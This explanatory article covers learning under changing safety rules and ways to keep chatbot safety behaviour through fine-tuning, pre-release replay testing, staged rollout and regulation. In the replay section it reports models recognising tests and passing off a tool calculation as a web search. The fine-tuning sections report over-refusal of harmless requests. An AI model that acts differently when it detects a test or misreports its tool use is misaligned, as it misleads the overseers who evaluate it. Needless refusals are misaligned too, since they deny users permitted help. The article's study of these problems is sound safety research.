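Low regret means little unless you know the comparator. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) shows why with a small game. The numbers below come from the paper, but a chatbot replaces its abstract player. Costs are measured relative to the limit, so the average cost must not exceed zero.

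| | Lenient day | Strict day |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost +1 |
| Cautious answers | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

If half the days are strict, three reasonable comparators earn very different rewards:

| Comparator | What it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy that meets the limit on average | Always gives full answers | 1 |
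| Best fixed policy that meets the limit every day | Gives full answers half the time | 0.25 |
| Best policy for each day, within that day's limit | Gives full answers on lenient days and half the time on strict days | 0.5 |

Dynamic regret is regret against a comparator that may change each round. Such a comparator is usually harder to match than a fixed one, but here it earns less reward than the first policy, because that policy can use lenient days to make up for strict ones.

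### The impossibility result

Mannor and colleagues proved that no learner can be sure of matching the first comparator while keeping its average cost within the limit. Their proof uses an adversary that decides which days are strict. The adversary makes every day strict while the chatbot has given full answers on more than 75% of all days so far. Once that share falls to 75%, the adversary makes as many days lenient as it has just made strict, then starts again.

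If the share of full answers never falls to 75%, the strict days never end, and the average cost settles at 0.5 or more. If it does fall to 75%, the lenient days that follow bring strict days back to half of the total. A chatbot that had always given full answers would then have earned 1 per day and met the limit. But the learner has earned at most 7/8 per day, because it has given full answers on at most that fraction of the days. For example, 75 full and 25 cautious answers on strict days, followed by 100 full answers on lenient days, earn an average of 0.75.

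During a run of strict days, the learner needs to be cautious only if no lenient days will follow, and it can't tell whether they will. Knowing the whole table of rewards and costs doesn't help, because the learner is uncertain about the order of the days.

Mannor and colleagues also worked out the most a learner can guarantee under a single constraint. In this game, this guarantee is one minus the share of strict days, or 0.5 when half the days are strict. The result rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible sequence of changes. Real rules don't change to defeat a chatbot, so a learner may do much better under ordinary drift.

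### Limiting the amount of change

A guarantee becomes possible again if the total amount of change is small. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, measure change by a quantity called corruption, C. For costs, it is

min over fixed costs g of Σ (distance between round t's average costs and g).

They calculate the same quantity for rewards, and C is the larger of the two. Their algorithm keeps both regret and violation to the order of √T + C, where T is the number of rounds. If T is 10,000 and C is 1,000, the bound is about 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, or 0.11 per round, ignoring constants. If C grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, which is consistent with the impossibility result.

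The ignored factors, ln T and the number of state–action pairs, are large. With five states and two actions, they multiply C by about 92 in the full bound. For C = 1,000, the bound exceeds nine per round, which is more than the worst policy could incur in such a small problem.

The algorithm works by widening its margins of error. It estimates the cost of each action in each state from n past visits. Without drift, a margin proportional to 1/√n covers the sampling error. Stradi and colleagues enlarge it to

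√(ln(2mTXA/δ) / 2n) + C/n + C/T,

where m is the number of constraints, X and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ sets the chance of error. The C/n term allows for drift in the observations. The C/T term covers the gap between the fixed costs g and the true average over the whole period. Suppose T is 10,000, C is 1,000, δ is 0.05, and there are ten state–action pairs and one constraint. After 5,000 visits the margin is 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 without drift.

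The learner subtracts this margin from each estimated cost and adds a similar one to each estimated reward. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that might meet the limit. This keeps the best safe policy available, but the learner also tries some unsafe ones. As it collects data, the margins shrink and it rules out the unsafe policies. Adding up the margins over all rounds gives the √T + C bound, apart from logarithms and constants.

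If C is unknown, a second algorithm runs several copies of the first, each with a different guess, and learns which one to follow. With 10,000 rounds it needs 14 copies. Its regret and violation are of the same order as the first algorithm's, provided that some policy keeps its average cost strictly below the limit and the operator can put a lower bound on that policy's safety margin. Running only one copy is risky because too high a guess admits more unsafe policies and too low a guess can exclude the best safe one.

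Corruption is a poor measure of permanent change. Suppose a bank bans fund recommendations halfway through 10,000 rounds, which raises their cost from 0 to 1. No fixed cost fits both halves, so the corruption C is 5,000 and the guarantee is almost useless. A variation budget adds up the changes from each round to the next, so the ban contributes only 1. Corruption works better for brief exceptions. If the cost jumps to 1 in 1,000 separate rounds and returns to 0 after each, C is 1,000 but the variation budget is 2,000, because each exception changes the cost twice.

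### Why safe days should not cancel harmful ones

The violation formula above lets a safe day offset a dangerous one. Stradi and colleagues instead count only the rounds that exceed the limit:

positive violation = Σ max(0, G_t(π_t) − α)

Suppose the limit is a 1% harm rate, and a chatbot's rate is 0% for nine days and 10% on the tenth. Its net violation is zero, because the nine days below the limit offset the tenth, but its positive violation is nine percentage points. Net counting makes sense for something like an energy supply, where a later surplus can cover an earlier shortfall, but it makes little sense for accidents, which safe days don't undo.

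Harm can still occur when the positive violation is zero, because the formula uses the policy's expected cost. A chatbot that stays exactly at a limit of 0.1% has no violation but still produces about ten harmful responses in every 10,000.

### Following a policy that changes

Two earlier papers use variation budgets and compare the learner with the best policy for each round. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) handles drift by restarting the learner's estimates at regular intervals, so that old data stop influencing them. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) also uses restarts, and one version of its method doesn't require a known variation budget.

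| | Ding and Lavaei | Wei and colleagues | Stradi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Best policy for each round, within that round's limit | Best policy for each round, within that round's limit | Best fixed policy that meets the limit on average |
| Knowledge of change | Total variation budgets | Total variation budget, or none in a slower version | C, or none in the second algorithm |
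| Safe policy | One within the limit in every round, plus either a known safety margin or known budgets for each period between restarts | One with a safety margin in every round | One strictly within the limit on average, if C is unknown |
| Can safe rounds cancel harmful ones? | Yes | Yes | No |

When the safety margin is known and the number of states is small, Ding and Lavaei bound both regret and net violation by the order of T^(2/3) B^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds and B is the variation budget. For 10,000 rounds and a budget of 1, both bounds are about 460. If the operator knows the budgets for each period instead of the margin, it can choose either bounds of about 460 on regret and 2,200 on violation, or bounds of about 1,000 on both. These figures ignore constants and can't be compared directly with √T + C, because the comparators differ. But they show why a variation budget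 is a better measure than corruption for a single permanent rule change.

Wei and colleagues report zero violation, but only as a net total and only after enough rounds. For the version with a known budget, their theorem requires about 10³⁶ rounds, even with one state, one action, one step per round and the largest possible safety margin. The algorithm may work well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

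### Stronger results from 2025 and 2026

Another way around the impossibility is to choose an easier comparator. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, compare their learner with the best fixed policy that meets the limit in every round. They prove that both regret and positive violation are of order √T, even when an adversary chooses the costs. This comparator can't use lenient rounds to offset strict ones, so the learner doesn't have to gamble on lenient rounds coming later. In the game above, however, the comparator earns only 0.25. The learner also needs to see the cost of every action after each round, including actions it didn't take.

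*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a comparator between these extremes, which meets the limit over every window of K rounds. Against such comparators, the paper's method can keep both regret and violation to the order of K^(1/3) T^(2/3), as summarized in *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025). With seven-day windows and 10,000 days, that is about 890, ignoring constants.

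A learner can also aim for only a fraction of the best reward. In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) guarantee a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward possible without constraints, minus regret of order √T. Here ρ is the safety margin of the safest policy in its worst state and round. With a margin of 0.25, the guarantee is 20% of that reward, and with the largest possible margin, 1, it is half. Under adversarial constraints, their violation bound also allows safe rounds to cancel harmful ones.

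*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) offers the most relevant improvement for an operator whose users change faster than its rules. It covers bandit problems, where the learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and there are no changing states. Rewards can change arbitrarily, and only drift in the constraints counts towards C. If the learner sees the constraint values of all actions, regret and positive violation are both of order √T + C. If it sees only the constraint values of the action it chose, violation stays at that order but regret rises to √T + C√T. In this second case, with 10,000 rounds and C = 100, the violation bound is about 200, but the regret bound exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing.

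Regret is worse in that case because the learner may stop trying an action that looked unsafe early on but would have been best over the whole period. To prevent this, the algorithm starts by choosing actions at random. Extending this random phase from roughly 100 rounds to 1,000 would lower the regret bound to about 2,000 but raise the violation bound to about 1,100.

Other recent work handles larger problems but assumes more stable constraints. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) achieves regret of order √T with very large numbers of states by describing them with linear features. The rewards can change adversarially, but the constraint costs come from a fixed distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover a rule change.

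### What a language model would need

These theorems can't certify a deployed chatbot, because it meets few of their conditions. Most of the algorithms need to observe the cost of each chosen action after every round, but reviewers check only a small share of a chatbot's responses and sometimes misjudge them. Random exploration is also hard to justify when some of the available actions are harmful.

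A safe policy must also exist, and the strongest guarantees require the operator to know one. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), Liu, Zhou and colleagues achieve zero violation with high probability by starting from a policy known to be strictly safe. Their algorithm adds a margin of error to its cost estimates, so it tries a new policy only when even the pessimistic estimate is within the limit. The proof assumes that rewards and costs don't drift. Refusing every request may not be a safe starting policy for a chatbot, because a refusal can itself do harm. A new rule can also make a previously safe policy unsafe.

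The number of states is another obstacle, because many of the bounds grow with it and a prompt of only ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰ forms. Linear features can reduce the problem, but only if they capture everything that determines rewards, costs and what happens next. Fine-tuning a neural network also doesn't solve the exact optimisation problems that these algorithms solve in each round.

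Finally, the operator needs a limit on future drift, but can't get one from past traffic. Stradi and colleagues let rewards and costs drift but assume that the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed. That assumption fails if users learn to respond differently to the chatbot. If the chatbot changes what users want, the mathematical model also has to include their preferences, as dynamic-reward decision processes do.

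The theory fits smaller decisions better, such as which of five filter settings to use each day. An operator could test every setting on the same drafts and have reviewers judge a sample to estimate how each would have performed, including those it didn't use. But the guarantees are too loose for rare harms. Even ignoring drift and constant factors, an average violation of 1/√T takes a million rounds to fall to 0.001, or more than 2,700 years of daily decisions.

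## Keeping safety behaviour through repeated updates

Developers who change a chatbot's weights, even by training on harmless data, have to protect its earlier safety training and then test whether it still works, because no theorem can certify that the chatbot is safe.

### Refusals lost to harmless training

An early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful responses to 31.8% of harmful test requests after training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Mixing in 500 safety examples lowered the rate to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

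Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, making 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with five harmless datasets. Most versions used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that are added to them. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

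Training on general instructions caused most of the safety loss. Llama-3.1-8B answered a request for help with robbing a bank after 200 training steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, but still refused after 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Developers can't assume that training on maths is safe, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial safety losses after GSM8K training in two models, including the same Llama model, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found losses in two older models. The training recipes and tests differed, which may explain the conflicting results.

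A model that refuses less after fine-tuning may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model's internal activity and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the first word of the answer, the gap shrank to a median of 38% of its original size where refusals had weakened, and 87% where they had not. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the output-side mechanism that produces refusals.

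If that is right, a developer may only need to restore the link between recognising harm and refusing, without teaching the model again what is harmful. A monitor that reads the request could also keep working after such an update, unlike the probes that failed when operators changed the model. The evidence is weaker for requests from unfamiliar sources, on which Cao and colleagues' probes were less accurate even before the update and kept 84% of their separation after it. The researchers also did not test whether the change before the first word causes the weaker refusals or only accompanies them.

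### How small losses add up

Suppose each update removes 3% of a model's remaining safety score. After ten updates the model keeps

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%

of the original score. If the developer compares each version with the one before and tolerates a 5% loss, all ten updates pass. Compared with the original model, the second update would already fail, because 0.97² is about 94%.

A small test may not detect such losses. If a model refuses 90% of 200 harmful prompts, the standard error of the refusal rate is about two percentage points, while a 3% relative loss lowers the rate by only 2.7 points.

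In practice, safety losses are less regular. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 52.1% to an average of 68.7% on Mistral-7B, and from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3-8B. The rate ended above its starting level in every order, but Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, and was highest when the science questions came last. In one order, Mistral's third update lowered the rate from 72.9% to 57.9%. The effect of an update therefore depends on what came before it, so a developer has to test the whole sequence.

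### SafeAnchor

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, set their safety limit relative to the original model. If θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ_t for the weights after update t, and S for the safety score, every version should satisfy

S(θ_t) ≥ (1 − ε) S(θ₀).

With ε = 5%, all the updates share one 5% allowance instead of each getting a new one.

SafeAnchor tries to meet this limit by finding the changes in weights that would most affect safe behaviour and keeping new training away from them:

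1. It takes 500 examples, including refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For each, it calculates the gradient g, which shows how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the probability of the desired response.
2. It averages the products g gᵀ to form a Fisher information matrix. The main eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which small changes affect the safety examples most. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the total.
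3. During training on a new task, it removes the part of each update that lies along those directions. If V contains the protected directions and g is now the task gradient, the basic rule is g̃ = g − VVᵀg.
4. After each task, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate is below 95% of the original, it trains for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and task data. It can repeat this once.
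5. It recalculates the directions for the updated model and merges them with the old ones.

Suppose a model has two weights, the task gradient is (3, 4), and the protected direction is the first weight. SafeAnchor uses (0, 4) instead, so the task can change only the second weight. In practice, it relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety, because strict protection makes tasks harder to learn. It also penalises changes in the model's responses to the safety examples. This penalty compares the model with its previous version, not the original, so on its own it would allow small changes to accumulate.

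Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medicine, then law, then programming. The safety score averages refusal of harmful prompts, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. All scores are out of 100:

| Method | Llama: safety | Llama: tasks | Mistral: safety | Mistral: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA training | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
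| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 52.1 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Projection after training (Safe LoRA) | 61.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| Removal of conflicting gradients (SafeGrad) | 67.4 | 59.2 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the protected directions. On Llama, strict protection alone gave a safety score of 79.6, and relaxing it in less important layers raised that to 82.4 while recovering 2.5 points on the tasks. The penalty added 1.3 points, and the checks and repairs added another 1.5. Only three repairs were needed in 15 updates, and each brought the model back above the threshold. The order of the three subjects made little difference, unlike in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment.

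SafeAnchor slows the loss of safety but doesn't stop it. Llama's final score of 85.2 is 6.8% below the original, which is outside the 5% tolerance. This may be because the check after each task covers only refusals, while the score also includes truthfulness and bias. When Guo and colleagues added finance and science, the score fell to 81.6, compared with 24.9 for ordinary training. That is a loss of about two points per update. If that rate continued, the model would keep about 79% of its original score after ten updates, not much more than the 74% in the example above.

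The benchmarks also don't measure over-blocking, so a model could raise its refusal score just by refusing more harmless requests.

### Constraining weights and activations together

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W, then applies a simple function. Ignoring that function and the product of the two changes, the change in the layer's output is roughly

W₀Δh + ΔW h₀,

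where W₀ and h₀ are the original weights and input. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue from this that a method has to limit both terms. Their method, CWAC, does so in two ways:

- **Weights.** It records the inputs X to a layer when the original model refuses harmful prompts, then allows only weight changes for which ΔW X is close to zero. The layer then gives nearly the same output for those inputs as before.
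- **Activations.** It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. During training, it penalises changes in the features associated with refusal.

The second constraint helps only because the first covers just some weights and some directions. For a fixed prompt, the input to a layer can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so a constraint that fixed every weight would also fix the activations.

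Across three tasks (sentiment, news topics and maths), CWAC had lower average harm scores than the other methods on all four models. The harm score is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Ordinary training | Best other defence | CWAC | Task accuracy: ordinary / CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 85.0% / 85.1% |
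| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 87.2% / 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 33.7 | 24.2 | 85.8% / 85.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 90.7% / 91.6% |

Another defence had lower harmful scores than CWAC in two of those 12 combinations of model and task, and on Gemma in a separate medical test, despite the abstract's claim that CWAC "consistently achieves the lowest harmful scores". Either constraint alone beat most of the other defences, and the two together worked best.

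These results don't show whether CWAC is better than SafeAnchor. The harm scores come from different prompts and judges, and Peng and colleagues mainly tested one fine-tuning task at a time. CWAC calculates its weight constraint once, from the original model, whereas SafeAnchor recalculates its directions after every task. Recalculating improved SafeAnchor's result by about five points, so a model trained with CWAC might lose more of its safety behaviour over a long sequence of tasks.

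### When the protected behaviour is out of date

Both methods preserve what a model used to do, including its mistakes. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show how much this matters by comparing two ways of using 500 safety examples kept in the training data. The first trained the model to match the original model's output probabilities on those examples (distillation). The second trained it on chosen responses, which refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The table gives averages over three task orders, and its harmless requests are ones that look dangerous.

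| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Chosen responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Distillation kept Mistral close to its original behaviour, so it still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. For the same reason, Llama still refused three-quarters of these harmless requests. Training on chosen responses corrected Mistral's tendency to answer harmful requests but made it refuse far too many harmless ones. Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these problems. On Mistral, raising the share of harmless examples from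 30% to 50% reduced these needless refusals by 11 to 15 points and increased harmful answers by one to six points.

A rule change makes the problem worse. Suppose a bank lifts its ban on fund recommendations, but the safety examples still contain refusals to recommend funds. SafeAnchor would protect the old refusals against the training meant to remove them, and its check could flag successful retraining as a loss of safety. CWAC's stored inputs and features would have a similar effect. A new ban could also be harder to teach if learning it requires changes in the protected directions.

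The developer should therefore relabel the safety examples before the update and recalculate the protected directions without merging in the outdated ones. The developer should also rescore the original model under the new rules, as with a drift monitor's baseline. If the original model does badly, the developer needs a fixed target, such as a maximum violation rate, instead of the original model's score. None of these experiments includes a rule change between updates, so how well the methods adapt to one is unknown.

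### Replaying past conversations

Whatever protection a developer uses, it needs to know how the new version will behave with real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test based on past traffic:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes identifying information.
2. It keeps each conversation up to one of the user's messages and deletes everything after it.
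3. The new model writes the next response.
4. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones.
5. After release, the same graders measure real traffic, which shows how good the predictions were.

The full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all tracked categories, including misaligned actions such as lying about using a tool, replay was right about the direction 84% of the time.

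The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 21. Replay predicted that the model would pass off a calculation in its browser tool as a web search 1.7 times in 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

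A method that takes far fewer resources did about as well overall. It assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as its predecessor, and it was more accurate than replay in nine of 20 categories. Replay also did not have a lower average error on the study's preregistered measure. Replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Replay is therefore most useful for finding what an update has changed, which is also what a developer most needs to know before release.

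Another advantage of replay is that it is harder to tell from real use than standard tests, which models often recognise. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified nearly all of the standard tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort the results of a replay.

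Agent runs are harder to replay because agents change files and contact other systems, and an unreleased model doing so could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls, its imitations were realistic enough that a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance.

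Outsiders can try a weaker version of the test that uses WildChat's public conversations instead of recent private traffic. This substitution raised the average error factor from 1.75 to 2.44.

### Requests that replay cannot contain

Every replayed conversation took place before the new model existed. If the new version can edit video and the old one couldn't, the sample will contain few requests to edit video, however many conversations the developer replays. The test also stops after one response, so it can't show how users will follow up on the new model's answers.

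Suppose replay correctly predicts a violation rate of 0.1% for familiar requests. After release, 5% of requests are of a new kind, and the model breaks the rules on 2% of them. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.2%,

twice the prediction, and nothing in the replay would have warned the developer.

In OpenAI's study, changes in the conversations contributed less to the error than flaws in the simulation. Without those flaws, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the study compared successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same would hold after a large change in what a model can do. The sample also left out business accounts, developers' own software and conversations with attached files.

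OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so developers still need tests written specifically for severe harms. They also need invented examples of requests that a new feature might attract.

### A fixed test set and a fresh one

A developer who tests each model update on the same prompts can compare scores across versions. But the prompts become less typical of current traffic, and repeated use makes the scores too optimistic.

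Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate versions, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and tests each on 2,000 prompts. The average candidate breaks the rules 20 times. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best result will be about 12 violations. A developer who selects that candidate will measure a rate of 0.6%, but its rate in use will still be 1%. This underestimate is smaller if the candidates fail on the same prompts, and it grows as the developer tries more candidates. It also grows if engineers study the failures and add similar examples to the training data, because the model can then improve on the test without improving elsewhere.

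Using separate sets for separate purposes reduces the problem:

| Test set | Purpose | How to keep it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | Choosing between candidates and finding faults | Use it freely, but don't report its score as the expected violation rate |
| Fixed core set | Detecting slow losses since the original model | Keep it out of training, test only finalists, and relabel it when the rules change |
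| Refreshed set | Estimating performance on current requests | Draw new prompts at random before each release, and run both the old and new versions on them |

Testing the old version of the model on each new set of prompts matters because the new set may be harder than the previous one. If the violation rate rises from 0.5% on last month's prompts to 0.8% on this month's, the cause could be the model or the prompts. If the old version also scores 0.8% on the new prompts, the update probably didn't cause the increase.

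### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and increases that share only if the results are acceptable. Nubank, a digital bank, checks changes to its customer-service agents in simulation before evaluating them with customers. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes and has exposed failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. A batch that small can find common faults but not rare ones. The simulation also replaces tools that change customers' records, so it can't show what would happen to the real systems.

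Randomly assigning users to the old or new version makes the live comparison fair. If a news event brings riskier requests, both versions receive them, so the difference between the versions still reflects the update. Comparing this week's new version with last week's old one would mix the effect of the update with the effect of the news.

A small first stage helps with rare harms mainly by limiting the damage. Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses a day, and an update raises the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A full release would cause 1,000 extra violations a day, while a release to 1% of traffic would cause ten. But reviewers would need to judge about 23,500 random responses from each version to detect the increase with 80% power at the 5% significance level. At 1% of traffic, the new version would take more than two days to produce that many. The developer can also use the continuous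 alarms described earlier, but those require labelled responses too.

The developer should limit how much worse each release can perform compared with both the previous version and a fixed reference. The first limit catches sudden failures, and the second catches slow declines. Both should apply to each kind of serious harm and to over-blocking.

If the new version fails, the developer can restore the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. This requires the old weights and the filter thresholds, probes, system prompt and version of the rules that were used with them. The old model may break a rule introduced since its release, in which case it needs a stricter filter until a corrected version is ready. A rollback also doesn't remove false information that an agent has saved in its memory or sent to someone else.

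Rollback works poorly against gradual losses. If ten updates have each removed 3% of the safety score, undoing the latest one recovers very little, and returning to the original discards every improvement since. With an update cycle as short as Cursor's five hours, dozens of versions may appear before reviewers notice a problem. The developer should therefore keep some older versions that passed the full set of tests, as well as the most recent one.

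### Official rules for changing a deployed system

Since December 2022, US law has allowed medical device makers to get some future changes approved in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, first issued in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. A change that follows the approved plan doesn't need a new submission, but a change outside the plan may need one.

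The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies.

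The high-risk duties, postponed this year, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. These duties and the FDA's plans cover an ordinary chatbot only if it serves one of the regulated purposes. Both systems also depend on the provider anticipating the change. A plan for retraining on new medical images can specify the data, tests and limits in advance, but a plan for requests that nobody has made yet is much harder to write.
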